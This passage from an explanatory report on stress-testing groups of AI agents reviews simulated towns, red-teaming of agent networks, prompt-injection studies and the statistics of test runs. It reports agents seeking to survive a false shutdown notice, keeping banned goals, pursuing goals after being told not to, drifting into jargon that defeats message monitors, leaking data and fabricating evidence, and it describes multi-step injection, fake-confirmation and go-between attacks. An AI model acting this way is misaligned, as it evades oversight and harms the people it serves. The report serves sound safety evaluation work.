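La Nación describes these as messages that the researchers couldn't understand, but The Insider reports more carefully that other language models scored the messages. The models were told to decide whether a technically trained observer could recover the general meaning. No person tried to decode all the messages. The agents produced 7.86 million words of conversation, which would take someone about 13 weeks to read at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week. But an automated judge badly misread agents' messages in Emergence's first study, so the percentages need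 to be checked against human readers' judgments.

Nitta said there was clear evidence of agents trying to be less transparent than his team expected, according to *Нова притеснителна симулация*. His company's report is more cautious and notes, in The Insider's summary, that shared jargon is not in itself a sign of deliberate concealment. The report's position is easier to defend. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, points out that researchers have studied the same process for twenty years, in simple computer models and human groups as well as in language models. In this process, someone introduces an expression, others adopt it, and soon nobody explains it. Doctors and sailors also use jargon, mostly without meaning to deceive anyone.

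The jargon is still a problem for some safety controls, whatever caused it. A filter that scans messages for suspicious wording will miss a request phrased in terms the agents have just invented, and a manager who has to approve an action may not understand the reason given for it. Jargon has much less effect on controls that check actions. Software that compares a payment with the policy records works equally well however the agents describe the payment. Structured message formats should also help, because an agent has less room for metaphor in a field that accepts only a date or an amount.

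A developer can test for this fairly easily by giving a sample of messages, at the end of each simulated week, to people who haven't followed the run and asking them what the agents are about to do. If their answers get less accurate from week to week, any control that depends on reading messages is getting weaker too.

### Phishing and a forged shutdown notice

Emergence also deliberately disrupted the towns. In a phishing test, malicious instructions misled a group of ten agents. According to 24 Kanal's *Чат-боти створили власну мову й приховують свої розмови від спостерігачів*, a Ukrainian report based on Euronews, the agents leaked information, transferred money, damaged databases and drew in other agents. The episode ended with the burning of the simulated central bank. In another scenario, Barkley reports, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted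 to "kill" one of their group. The vote is a second reason not to rely on agents to approve each other's decisions.

An agent can recognise a threat and still fail to act on it, and the amount of damage doesn't show which step failed. One agent may not notice that a message is phishing. Another may call it suspicious in its notes but follow the instructions anyway, or ignore them without warning anyone. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to record whether each agent that opened the message identified the threat, whether it warned the others and whether it followed the instructions. These failures also need different remedies. A filter helps agents that don't notice the threat, while those that notice it but do nothing need an alarm that is easy to trigger. For agents that notice it and comply, the only dependable control is probably one outside the agent, such as a block on transfers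 to unknown recipients.

Nitta told La Nación that a gap between capability and safety surprised him more than the changes in language, because his team had assumed that more capable models would be safer.

The researchers also spread a false report that human lawmakers were preparing to close the agents' world. Agents that believed it looked for ways to survive being deleted. Separately, some agents kept pursuing a goal after being told not to, according to *Нова притеснителна симулация*.

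The objection about role-play is especially strong here. In the first study, agents were told in their prompts that they would die if their energy ran out and that their ultimate goal was to live and thrive. In the second, each agent also had an overall goal for its "life" in the town. An agent that looks for a way to survive under such instructions is partly following them, so the result is weak evidence that a customer-service agent would resist being switched off. But businesses also give agents goals that a shutdown would interrupt, and it would be unwise to build a shutdown control that works only if the agents cooperate.

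As in the first study, the towns used different models but had the same safeguards. The phishing test shows that an attack can spread through a group and do serious damage inside the simulation. To find out what would have stopped it, Emergence could load the same saved town twice, send the same messages to both copies, and require independent confirmation of large transfers in only one.

### Other long runs

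Few other studies are comparable. Smallville and Project Sid were much shorter. The AI Village has run for much longer, but its agents use real email and websites. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) followed six agents for two weeks on a live chat server, where twenty researchers made requests of them and looked for weaknesses. The AI Village and *Agents of Chaos* are closer to field trials than to simulations, since their agents could affect things outside the experiment. Emergence therefore designed, ran and scored the two most detailed simulations of this length. A repeat by another team, with ordinary office tasks instead of the survival game, would be more useful than a third town from Emergence.

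## Do controls hold when a message or an agent is hostile?

In the phishing test in Emergence World 2, agents that followed the malicious instructions also drew in other agents. Such attacks rely on prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a message or document as an instruction. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) traces this to language models' inability to tell instructions from data in their input. An injection is direct if it comes from the agent's user and indirect if it is in something the agent reads while it works, such as a web page or an email.

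Hostile text can also pass from one connected agent to another. The first agent reads the text and writes a message based on it, and the next agent receives that message as work from a fellow agent. A filter that scans only web pages and tool results doesn't check this message, because it comes from inside the group.

*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes two early experiments from 2024 in which malicious instructions spread between agents. In *Prompt Infection*, a compromised agent copied a malicious instruction and sent it to connected agents. In *Agent Smith*, an instruction hidden in an image spread through the agents' memories and conversations.

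### Why one agent and one message are not enough

A simple security test sends one agent one hostile message and records whether the agent obeys. The result may not hold for a group, because models respond differently to other agents than to users. *When Child Inherits* (2026) cites experiments in which models complied with malicious requests from another agent that they had resisted when asked directly.

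An agent usually summarises or rewords a message before passing it on, so the second agent reads a different text from the one in the test. An agent that saves the instruction in its memory may act on it days later.

The more agents receive hostile messages, the more likely it is that at least one gives in. If ten agents each resist 95% of hostile messages and receive one each, there is about a 40% chance that at least one gives in, assuming their responses are independent. The consequences depend on what that agent can do and whom it can contact, and a test of one agent can't measure them.

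### A simulated market

Two Microsoft studies found quite different results when they tested how well agents resist hostile messages. The first, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. A customer's agent searches for a restaurant or contractor, asks businesses about prices and services, receives proposals and pays for one of them. All the data are invented, and the team ran each experiment five times.

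Some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. They claimed false awards, made up reviews, spread scare stories about competitors, or included a weaker or stronger prompt injection. Bansal and colleagues compared the payments these businesses received with what they received when their descriptions were honest.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them but was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger prompt injection. With GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, prompt injection often sent every payment to the manipulator. False awards and reviews also worked on the two small models. The paper counts GPT-4.1 among the resistant models, but a chart caption in *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's blog post on the same study, describes it as significantly more vulnerable than Gemini.

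Another model, Qwen3-14B, paid manipulators very little, but only because it rarely managed to pay anyone.

The market also had a weakness that a business could exploit without hostile text. Every model chose the first proposal it received 60–100% of the time. Sonnet 4.5, which resisted manipulation best, chose the first proposal every time in some conditions. A dishonest business could therefore get Sonnet agents to choose it by replying quickly, and a filter would not flag its messages.

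### A network of always-on agents

The second study, Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), used an internal platform with more than 100 agents. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Each agent acted for a person and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a GPT-5-class model. The agents were activated by a timer every few minutes and could post in a forum, send private messages, trade and make payments. They had been conversing for weeks by the time of the tests.

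The platform had some basic safety controls. Agents voted on each other's posts, and an agent with a low reputation lost access to some tools. Agents also had to wait 30 minutes between posts and could take only a limited number of actions.

In one test, the attacker sent a single message to one agent in a group of six. All six agents revealed private data, and each chose another agent and passed the message on. The message eventually returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, using more than 100 model calls that the agents' owners paid for. The agents' action limits did stop it, but only after every agent had leaked data.

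Published accounts differ on how far this message spread. Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) write in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* that single messages passed through more than 100 agents. The original account reports only six, and the larger figure may come from the size of the platform.

The other attacks turned ordinary cooperation, and in some cases the safeguards themselves, against the agents:

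- **False accusation:** The attacker persuaded one agent to accuse another of suspicious behaviour and nudged a few more to support the claim. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented evidence. An agent that objected received more downvotes than upvotes, so the reputation system punished the agent that was right.
- **Fake confirmation:** The attacker ran three accounts that vouched for each other. Agents that tried to check a request ended up asking the attacker. One agent handed over summaries of its private conversations, and another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions.
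- **Use of a go-between:** The attacker asked one agent to collect information from another. The go-between wrote its own friendly questions, and the target revealed details such as its owner's medical schedule. Nothing in the questions pointed to the attacker.

As the fake confirmations show, the common safeguard of requiring a second agent to confirm a transfer helps only if the software establishes who controls that agent. Some agents on the platform did refuse, on the grounds that agreement among strangers proved nothing.

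A few agents also began to defend the group without specific instructions. One regularly posted warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a statement on privacy that became a top post. Other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

This is encouraging, but there was no second network without the privacy post, so it is hard to know how much the post contributed. The warnings also spread in much the same way as the false accusation, through posts and votes, so a rule that slows down popular posts would slow both.

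### Why the two results differ

Huang and colleagues describe the change from one study to the next as a result of moving to a network, where even strong models struggled. The network may well have made the agents more vulnerable, but several other things changed at the same time:

| | Simulated market | Agent network |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven with manipulation results, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models |
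| Source of the hostile text | A business's description | Messages and posts from other agents |
| What the attacker wanted | A purchase | Private data, influence or further spread |
| Agents' history | No learning from earlier purchases | Weeks of conversations and relationships |
| Evidence | Payments counted over five runs | Individual cases |

The most resistant model in the market, Sonnet 4.5, wasn't on the network. GPT-4o was, but it had already done badly in the market. Neither account of the market study discusses how GPT-5 responded to manipulation, and Microsoft Research doesn't break down the network results by model. The two studies therefore can't show that any particular model resists an attack in a market but not on a network.

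The market study measured how often a fixed set of tricks worked, while the network study describes attacks that succeeded. This proves that those attacks are possible, but not that they usually work.

Huang and colleagues offer another explanation, that models resist familiar tricks better than unfamiliar ones. They used 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many on subjects unrelated to trade, to generate about 30,000 negotiating tactics. Many of the tactics were absurd and would not fool a person. They tested the tactics in a small market with one buyer and one seller. When GPT-5 played both sides without special tactics, neither agent took a loss in any of 1,000 rounds. When the buyer used the generated tactics, the seller sometimes accepted less than the goods were worth to it. Huang and colleagues suggest that safety training mostly covers tricks that work on people. Their results show that a fixed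 list of attacks can miss weaknesses, but a test with only two agents can't show how attacks spread through a larger group.

A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. A tester could use the same models and hostile text in every run, but deliver the text as a business description in some runs and as a message from a familiar agent in others.

### Long attacks on a single agent

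Two more controlled studies examined attacks that take many steps. Both tested single agents, so their results concern how easily an attacker can compromise one member of a group, not how this affects the other members.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, tested agents on six models with 644 cases in 28 simulated environments. In one comparison, they placed hostile instructions in material that the agent read during its work. The one-shot version made its demand all at once. The long version divided the harmful task into steps, linked them to the agent's real work and adjusted them as the agent responded. The team also tried the long attack with a detector, a small model trained to spot malicious instructions. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

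| Model | One-shot attack | Long attack | Long attack with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The one-shot attack on GPT-5.1 succeeded about one time in fifty and the long attack about one time in five, so a developer who tried only the one-shot attack would have underestimated the model's failure rate. Despite its perfect score, Claude was vulnerable to other attacks. It completed a harmful task 73.3% of the time when a malicious user split the task into harmless-looking requests, and planting false entries in its memory worked 38.8% of the time.

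Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences designed for one-shot attacks don't reliably stop long ones, which is fair across all five of their attack types. The detector did well in the table above but much worse against false memories, where it lowered the attack success rate on Gemini only from 67.3% to 55.1%. Reminding the agent to be safe worked better than a standard content filter when a user tried to talk the agent into a harmful task, but on most models the filter worked better when the user split the task up. Their comparison covers only attack success, not how much each defence reduced the agent's useful work.

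*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied harm that can follow from innocent requests. For example, a user asks an agent to send a report to a contact, and a misleading entry elsewhere causes an internal document to leave the company. The software maps which tools can lead to which others, builds scenarios from the map and uses the results to design new scenarios. The simulated environment had 30 services and 914 tools.

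Of the 250 scenarios for each model, 7.6% ended in harm for Claude Opus 4.8, 18.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.6% for GLM-5.2. The software was searching for harm, so these aren't rates for everyday use. Opus 4.8 also generated the scenarios and the tools' responses, so its own low rate is harder to interpret. Jung and colleagues ran each configuration once and counted a scenario as harmful only if two LLM judges agreed that it was. Requiring only one judge to find harm would have raised the rates by 15 to 30 percentage points.

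On the same four models, X-AgentRed found harm in an average of 19.2% of scenarios, compared with 2.7% and 10.5% for two earlier attack methods. A low rate may therefore mean that the agent is safe, or just that the tester's method is weak.

AgentLAB's attacks succeeded more often when the attacker had more turns, while longer planned paths in X-AgentRed did not consistently cause more harm. These results are compatible because an extra turn in AgentLAB gives the attacker another chance, whereas an extra step in X-AgentRed also has to go as planned. Jung and colleagues add that longer paths may give safety checks more opportunities to intervene. For a long-running group of agents, the number of chances an attacker gets probably matters more than the length of any one attack.

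### When does a hostile message spread?

A simple model, borrowed from the study of disease, can show when a message that compromises one agent will spread. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose each affected agent contacts five unaffected agents, and each of these accepts the message with probability 0.3. The average number of new cases from one case is:

*R* = contacts × chance of acceptance × share that passes the filter

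Without a filter, *R* is 5 × 0.3 × 1 = 1.5. Each case leads to more than one new case on average, so the number of cases can grow. A filter that stops 40% of the messages lets 60% through, which reduces *R* to 5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the spread then tends to die out.

The filter stops fewer than half of the messages, but in this example stopping more than a third is enough to bring *R* below 1. The group still isn't safe, because with *R* at 0.9, one initial case leads to an average of ten affected agents, counting the first, and each of them may have leaked something.

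When there are few cases, the message can also die out by chance. If the agents respond independently, this happens about 32% of the time without a filter. So a tester who runs the protected group once and sees the message disappear has learned very little about the filter.

The model assumes that agents contact each other at random, so no agent is more central than another. It also assumes that few agents are affected, so almost every agent they contact is still unaffected. Finally, it assumes that the chance of acceptance and the filter's success rate stay constant.

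Real groups easily break the first two assumptions. One forum post can reach every agent, and a coordinating agent may contact far more agents than its workers do. In Microsoft's group of six, each agent passed the message to one other, and every agent accepted it. *R* would be 1 in this model, but the group soon ran out of unaffected agents and the message passed through the same agents again.

An attacker can adapt to the filter, so the share of messages it stops may not stay fixed. If rewording the message reduces that share from 40% to 20%, *R* rises from 0.9 to 1.2 and the number of cases can grow again. The attacker could also make the message more persuasive. If acceptance rises from 0.3 to 0.5, *R* returns to 1.5 even though the filter still stops 40% of messages.

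A limit on contacts doesn't depend on recognising hostile text, so rewording the text can't defeat it. If each affected agent can contact only three others, *R* is 0.9 even without a filter. But an hourly limit may only slow the spread. An agent with a hostile instruction in its memory can contact three agents in one hour and three more in the next, so somebody has to find the agent and remove the instruction before then.

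### Measuring a defence in a group

*Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread themselves among agents, reports that a warning in the agents' instructions had a "somewhat general protective effect". The warning was aimed at messages that clearly instructed agents to spread them, and messages without such an instruction tended to die out. Anthropic's Sonnet and stronger Claude models behaved as if they already had the warning. But the false accusation in Microsoft's test drew in agents that chose to join the discussion, so a warning about self-spreading instructions might not have stopped it.

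*INFA-Guard* (2026) compares a new guard with earlier ones when whole groups of agents are attacked with misleading messages, hostile tool results or false memories. It measures the share of agents that behave maliciously or wrongly and whether the majority of the group still gets the right result. The first measure probably matters more where one agent has special powers. If the insurer's payment agent follows a hostile instruction, it doesn't help that the other two refused. Both measures apply to groups under attack, so neither shows how much useful work the guard blocks.

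*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that 33 of 41 defences required extra computing. Most of the defences couldn't support tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what it reads. Nearly every handoff between agents is such a task, because the receiving agent has to act on the other's message. A rule that made agents ignore all instructions from each other would stop many attacks, but it would also stop the group from working.

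The insurer could measure both effects with the same kind of comparison it used for its other safeguards, but the attack should adapt to the control rather than follow a fixed script. Replaying the same fault in both groups is a fair test against accidents, because they don't change in response to the control. If the insurer develops an attack against the unprotected group and then replays it against the protected one, the control will probably look more effective than it is. A 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, cited in *AgentLAB*, found that attackers who adapted to defences against prompt injection could get past them.

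A fairer test lets the attacker develop its method separately against each version of the group, with the same number of attempts against each. The insurer should set that number before the test and report it with the result, because a defence that withstands 20 attempts may fail after 2,000.

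## How many runs, and how long, are enough?

A group of agents that gets through 20 simulated runs without a failure could still fail in about one run in eight. At that rate, 20 clean runs would happen by luck about 7% of the time, which is too often to rule out that failure rate.

Suppose each run fails with probability *p* and the runs are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect or predict the result of another. The chance of *n* clean runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

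upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If no run fails, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 95% after one run, 13.9% after 20, and just under 1% after 299. For a large number of runs *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The bound is an upper limit on how often the group fails, not an estimate of it. A group that fails in 1% of runs will usually pass 20 runs, so the developer can't tell it apart from a group that never fails. One failure in 299 runs raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the developer would need 473 runs with only that one failure to get below 1% again. If the developer fixes the cause instead, the system has changed and the count starts again. The developer should also set the number of runs in advance, because the bound no longer holds if testing continues until the result looks good.

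It probably doesn't take 299 runs to check that a spending limit written in ten lines of code works. The formula leaves out everything the developer knows about how the system works, whereas a programmer can read the code and check that it refuses every order above the limit. But reading the code won't show whether the agents will find a way around the limit, as the retailer's stock agent did with its $9,999 orders. That depends on how the agents behave, and for now the main way to find out is to run them.

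Most long simulations fall far short of these numbers. Emergence AI ran each town in its second study only once, and its researchers warn that the results can't show how often the effects occur, according to Inc. Russia, a publication for entrepreneurs. An event that didn't happen in a town's only run could still have a probability as high as 95%, and one that did happen could have a probability as low as 5%. The probability could be even lower for the most striking events, because people pick them out afterwards from everything that might have happened in eight towns.

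All seven towns that received the false report of a shutdown acted on it before checking it. If these had been seven independent runs of one system, the same reasoning would put the rate of this behavior at 65% or more. But the towns ran on different models, so the result is better evidence about how agents in general tend to behave in Emergence's game than about any one model.

### An interval for the insurance test

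The insurer found an unauthorised payment in 12 of 60 runs without its two safeguards and in 3 of 60 with them, a difference of 15 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval for the difference is:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

With *p*₁ = 0.20, *p*₂ = 0.05 and 60 runs in each arm, the interval runs from 3.5 to 26.5 percentage points. The safeguards probably help, but the benefit could be much smaller or larger than the insurer observed. The approximation is poor with only three failures in one arm, but a method designed for small counts gives a similar interval of about 3 to 27 percentage points.

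The insurer knows much less about what the automatic stop adds to the structured handoff. Harmful runs fell from 4 to 3 when the insurer added the stop, but the interval for that difference extends from a reduction of 10 percentage points to an increase of almost 7.

Comparisons require more runs as failures become rarer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 20% to 5%, the insurer needs about 75 runs per arm. To detect a drop from 2% to 0.5%, which is the same proportional improvement, it needs about 860 per arm.

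### Ten agents are not ten tests

A developer can't save money by counting agents instead of runs, because ten agents in one town don't provide ten independent results. The agents read the same notices, talk to each other and often run on the same model. Reid and colleagues use the term "monoculture collapse" for the failure of agents that share a weakness because they are built on similar models.

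The design effect measures how much information this overlap costs:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of agents in each world, and *ρ* is the within-world correlation, which is 0 if agents in the same world are no more alike than agents in different worlds and 1 if all agents in a world behave identically. With ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the ten agents provide as much information as about 1.8 independent agents (10 ÷ 5.5).

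Adding agents to a single world barely helps. At the same correlation, a thousand agents in one world provide slightly less information than two independent agents, while twenty separate worlds of ten agents each provide as much as about 36 independent agents.

The value of 0.5 is only an assumption. A developer has to run several worlds to estimate the real correlation, because a single world can't show how much worlds differ. Emergence's second study suggests that an agent's world strongly affects its behavior. Inc. Russia reports that some agents committed dozens or even hundreds of harmful or unwanted acts a day in single-model towns but almost completely stopped when they lived alongside other models. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports that agents in the Gemini town could pick up the phishing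 attack from each other without seeing the original message.

Counting actions can be even more misleading than counting agents. On day 13, the researchers gave the towns a search tool that could read other agents' private diaries. Qubit reports that nine agents in the Gemini town ran 185 searches in total, but one of them ran 140, so the total mostly reflects that agent's behaviour.

If the failure belongs to the whole group, such as a wrong payment that passes through three agents, each run gives one result however many agents took part. Runs may not be independent either. The insurer's 60 runs per arm came from 20 scenarios with three runs each. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2, and the 60 runs provide about as much information as 30 independent runs. The interval for the safeguards' benefit would then stretch from −1 to 31 points, which includes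 zero. Because both arms used the same scenarios, the insurer can first calculate the difference within each scenario, so that a scenario that is hard for both versions doesn't add noise to the comparison.

### Runs that end early

The Grok town in Emergence's second study ended on the fourth day, and the phishing campaign ran from the fourth day to the seventh. Inc. Russia reports that seven towns lasted long enough to face the attack. The Grok town therefore has no recorded phishing failures, but this is not evidence that its agents would have resisted.

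One remedy is to divide failures by agent-days, where an agent-day is one agent active for one day. In the first study, the Gemini town had 683 offences over 150 agent-days, or about 4.6 per agent-day. The Grok town had 183 offences over at most 40 agent-days, so its rate was at least about 4.6, and probably higher because some agents died before the fourth day. The mixed town had 237 offences, but seven of its agents died, so its rate could be anywhere from 1.6 to 5.3 per agent-day, depending on when they died.

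A rate works well for offences that happen repeatedly. For a failure that matters the first time it happens, such as a leaked secret, a survival curve is more useful because it shows the share of runs that have not failed by each day. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, calculates the share of remaining runs that get through each day on which a failure occurs, then multiplies those shares together.

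Take 20 invented runs of 15 days each. Two fail on day four, four stop on day six because of a computer fault, and two more fail on day nine:

| Day | Runs still going | Failures | Share that got through | Survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 2 | 18/20 | 90% |
| 9 | 14 | 2 | 12/14 | 77% |

Counting the four interrupted runs as successes would give a survival rate of 80%, and discarding them would give 75%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate instead includes each interrupted run up to the point where it stopped.

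It assumes that the interrupted runs would have gone on to fail as often as the others. This is reasonable if a power cut stopped them, but not if an operator stopped the runs that looked worrying, or if all the agents in a town ran out of energy. The last case is itself a failure, and the developer should report it separately.

### From two weeks to a year

Suppose ten agents complete a 15-day run, or 150 agent-days, without a failure. If the risk is constant and failures are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is e^(−150*λ*), where *λ* is the number of failures per agent-day. That chance falls to 5% when *λ* is about 0.02, which is the 95% upper bound on *λ*.

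A company that then deploys 100 agents for 300 days will run them for 30,000 agent-days. At the upper bound of 0.02 failures per agent-day, it could have about 600 failures, even though the test had none. The true number may also be zero. To lower the upper bound to one expected failure over the same period, the company would need about 90,000 agent-days without a failure, or 600 runs like the first.

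Even the figure of 600 may be too optimistic, because it holds only if the risk is constant. If an error becomes dangerous only after several rounds of summarising, the risk might be close to zero for 15 days and rise sharply in the fourth week. Repeating the 15-day run a thousand times wouldn't reveal that rise.

The risk can also change with the size of the group. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If failures arise between pairs and every pair interacts as often as before, the same clean test is consistent with up to about 6,600 failures instead of 600. The increase would be much smaller if each agent works with only a few others regardless of the group's size. A developer can check for this effect by running groups of five, ten and twenty agents before committing to a hundred.

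There is no standard length for a run, but it should at least continue well past the event that tests the control. In the DeepSeek town, agents checked the false report and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes. A run that stopped there would have shown a quick recovery. But Qubit reports that over the next five days, agents still treated the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, 56 of them by the agent that had published the correction. In the Gemini town, an agent tried to reopen the phishing link 46 hours after the campaign had ended.

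The side effects of a control can also take time to appear. The Claude town's agents set themselves the goal of contacting people outside the simulation and, according to Inc. Russia, kept it through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their instructions. When the researchers closed the channel, the agents took a "vow of silence", and the number of messages between them fell by about 81%, despite instructions to keep working. If the test had ended as soon as the block took effect, the researchers would have recorded a success and missed the lost work.

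A plot of failures per day can help show whether a run was long enough. If the rate is still rising on the last day, the run was too short. A flat rate is more reassuring, but it could still rise after the test ends. It therefore makes sense to split the budget between many short runs, which give independent evidence about early failures, and a few much longer ones.

### Failures too rare to wait for

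If a failure happens once in several thousand runs, testers are unlikely to find it by repeating ordinary runs. They can instead create the conditions that lead to it, as the insurer did when it planted a false document in every run. With both safeguards on, 5% of those runs ended in a wrong payment. To estimate the rate in normal use, the insurer has to multiply that 5% by the chance that such a document arrives. If one arrives in 2% of ten-day periods, the estimated rate is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or one wrong payment in a thousand periods.

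The 2% has to come from outside the simulation, and any error in it changes the estimate in proportion. If the true figure is 10%, the estimate should be five times as high. The calculation also leaves out wrong payments with other causes, and the simulated stress may be harsher or milder than anything the system will meet in use.

Several stresses in one run are not separate tests, because one can affect how agents respond to the next. Emergence sent its phishing messages, false shutdown report and diary-search tool to the same towns in the same order. The phishing attack emptied the Gemini town's accounts before the false report arrived. Its agents might have reacted differently to the report if the town had been undamaged.

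A second approach uses saved states to break a rare failure into more common steps. Suppose the insurer wants to know how often a wrong payment happens when nobody has planted a false document:

1. It starts 200 runs. In 20 of them, the intake agent misreads a policy and saves a false note. The software saves the state of each of these runs at that moment.
2. It resumes each of the 20 saved states ten times. In 20 of these 200 continuations, the assessment agent approves a claim because of the note, and the software saves the state again.
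3. It resumes each of these new states ten times. In 10 of the 200 continuations, the payment goes out.

The estimated probability is 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one run in 2,000. With complete runs from the start, the insurer would need about 6,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure. With this method, which statisticians call splitting, it used 600 runs, most of them partial.

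The probabilities in the second and third steps are conditional, so each applies only to runs that have already reached that step. Multiplying the agents' separate error rates instead could seriously understate the risk if the agents share a model, because their errors would probably overlap and the true risk could be many times the product.

Splitting can also bias the estimate. Restarting only from the most alarming saved state makes the estimate too high, so the restarts should cover all the states that reached the step, in proportion to how often they arose. The estimate will be too low if failures can also happen without one of the chosen steps, for example if the assessment agent misreads the policy without any note. Ten continuations from one state also share a history, so they provide overlapping evidence, as ten agents in one town do. Even without that overlap, the 95% interval in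 this example would run from about one in 4,600 to one in 900.

### What repetition costs

Emergence World 2 gives a rough idea of how much computation a long run takes. Inc. Russia reports that it used more than 850,000 model calls and close to 50 billion tokens. *Нова притеснителна симулация* gives the same figures, but both reports presumably rely on Emergence's own, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them.

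The figure of fifty billion tokens is credible, even though the conversations total only 7.86 million words, because nearly all the tokens must have been input to the models. It works out at about 59,000 tokens per call, which is plausible if the software resends each agent's memories, recent conversations and tool descriptions at every turn, as it did in the first study. Six towns ran for 16 days, the mixed town for 21 and Grok's for about four, which makes 121 town-days, or at most 1,210 agent-days. Each agent therefore made about 700 calls a day, or one every two minutes.

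On these figures, an agent-day uses about 41 million tokens, and a town run for 16 days uses about 6.6 billion. The next table assumes an average price of $1 per million tokens. Real prices vary widely between models, and providers often charge less for text the model has recently processed, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Clean runs of a 16-day town | Upper bound on failure per run | Tokens | Cost at $1 per million |
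|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 6.6 billion | $6,600 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 132 billion | $132,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 396 billion | $396,000 |
| 299 | just under 1% | 2.0 trillion | $2.0 million |

If each town runs in real time, running 299 of them one after another would take 13 years. Running them in parallel would be faster but would use just as many tokens.

The insurer's test is smaller. It has four arms of 60 runs each, and three agents work for ten days in each run, which adds up to 7,200 agent-days. If its agents were as busy as Emergence's, they would use about 300 billion tokens, which would cost $300,000 at the same price. They would probably use far fewer, because a claims agent has nothing to do until a claim arrives.

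A developer should first decide what failure rate is tolerable, then work out how many runs it would take to demonstrate it. Showing that a failure happens no more than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without that failure, which would cost almost $200 million for a town like Emergence's. Hardly any developers will pay that. Those who don't can't claim to have demonstrated such a low rate, and would do better to limit the damage from each failure, for instance by capping the total that the payment agent can send in a day.

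## Do simulated results predict what happens after deployment?

A developer who sees 299 runs without a failure can be fairly confident that the group of agents fails in under 1% of runs of that simulation. The customers, tools and outside agents are different in real use, so the failure rate may be different too. More runs reduce only the error due to chance, so the estimate can still be wrong if the simulation is inaccurate.

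### Five kinds of validity

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues divide the validity of a test into five kinds. The examples below apply them to the insurer's agents:

| Kind | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the situations that matter? | Every run contains a false document, but the intake and assessment agents never work from different editions of a policy |
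| Criterion | Does the score agree with an outcome that people already trust? | Groups that do well in the handoff test should make fewer wrong payments in use |
| Construct | Does the measure capture what it is supposed to? | The number of returned forms is a poor measure of errors caught, because the software also returns some valid claims |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Two agents on the same model understand each other's notes, but a repair firm's agent may not |
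| Consequential | What happens if people rely on a wrong result? | The insurer stops checking payments by hand because the group passed, so a wrong payment goes unnoticed for weeks |

A test can be strong on one kind of validity and weak on another. The insurer's comparison of its payment ledger with the policy records has high construct validity because it detects wrong payments, which are the harm the insurer wants to prevent. But its external validity is poor if the false documents in the simulation are easier to spot than those the system would receive after deployment. Criterion validity is the hardest to establish before release because the outcomes that would confirm the test results haven't happened yet.

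### Where a simulation differs from real use

The most familiar simplifications in simulations are tidy inputs and short tool lists, but developers can also forget to simulate the platform that runs the agents. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examines whether ordinary events such as restarts, replacements and shutdowns break agents that otherwise work correctly. An agent that keeps its notes in temporary storage could get through a 15-day simulation on a machine that never restarts, then lose them the first time its machine restarts after deployment.

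Simulated customers are probably too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 real people on τ-bench, a customer-service test. The simulators created an "easy mode" that inflated the agents' success rates. They also gave uniformly positive feedback, while real people expressed dissatisfaction. The test's automatic scores were unrelated to the quality people perceived, so they lacked criterion validity. The study covered only customers, but a simulated version of another company's agent may well be too easy to deal with for similar reasons, especially if it runs on the same model as the agents under test.

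A simulated agent standing in for a supplier's agent has no commercial interests of its own. The real agent works for the supplier, which can replace the agent's model without notice. Group size also matters, because a test with ten agents can't reveal a problem that appears only with fifty or more.

Simulations can also make agents look less safe than they are, because some test conditions are harsher than real use. For example, the insurer plants a false document in every run, and Emergence gives its residents an arson tool. Without measurements from real use, a developer can't tell whether a simulation overstates or understates safety overall.

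### Can agents recognise a test?

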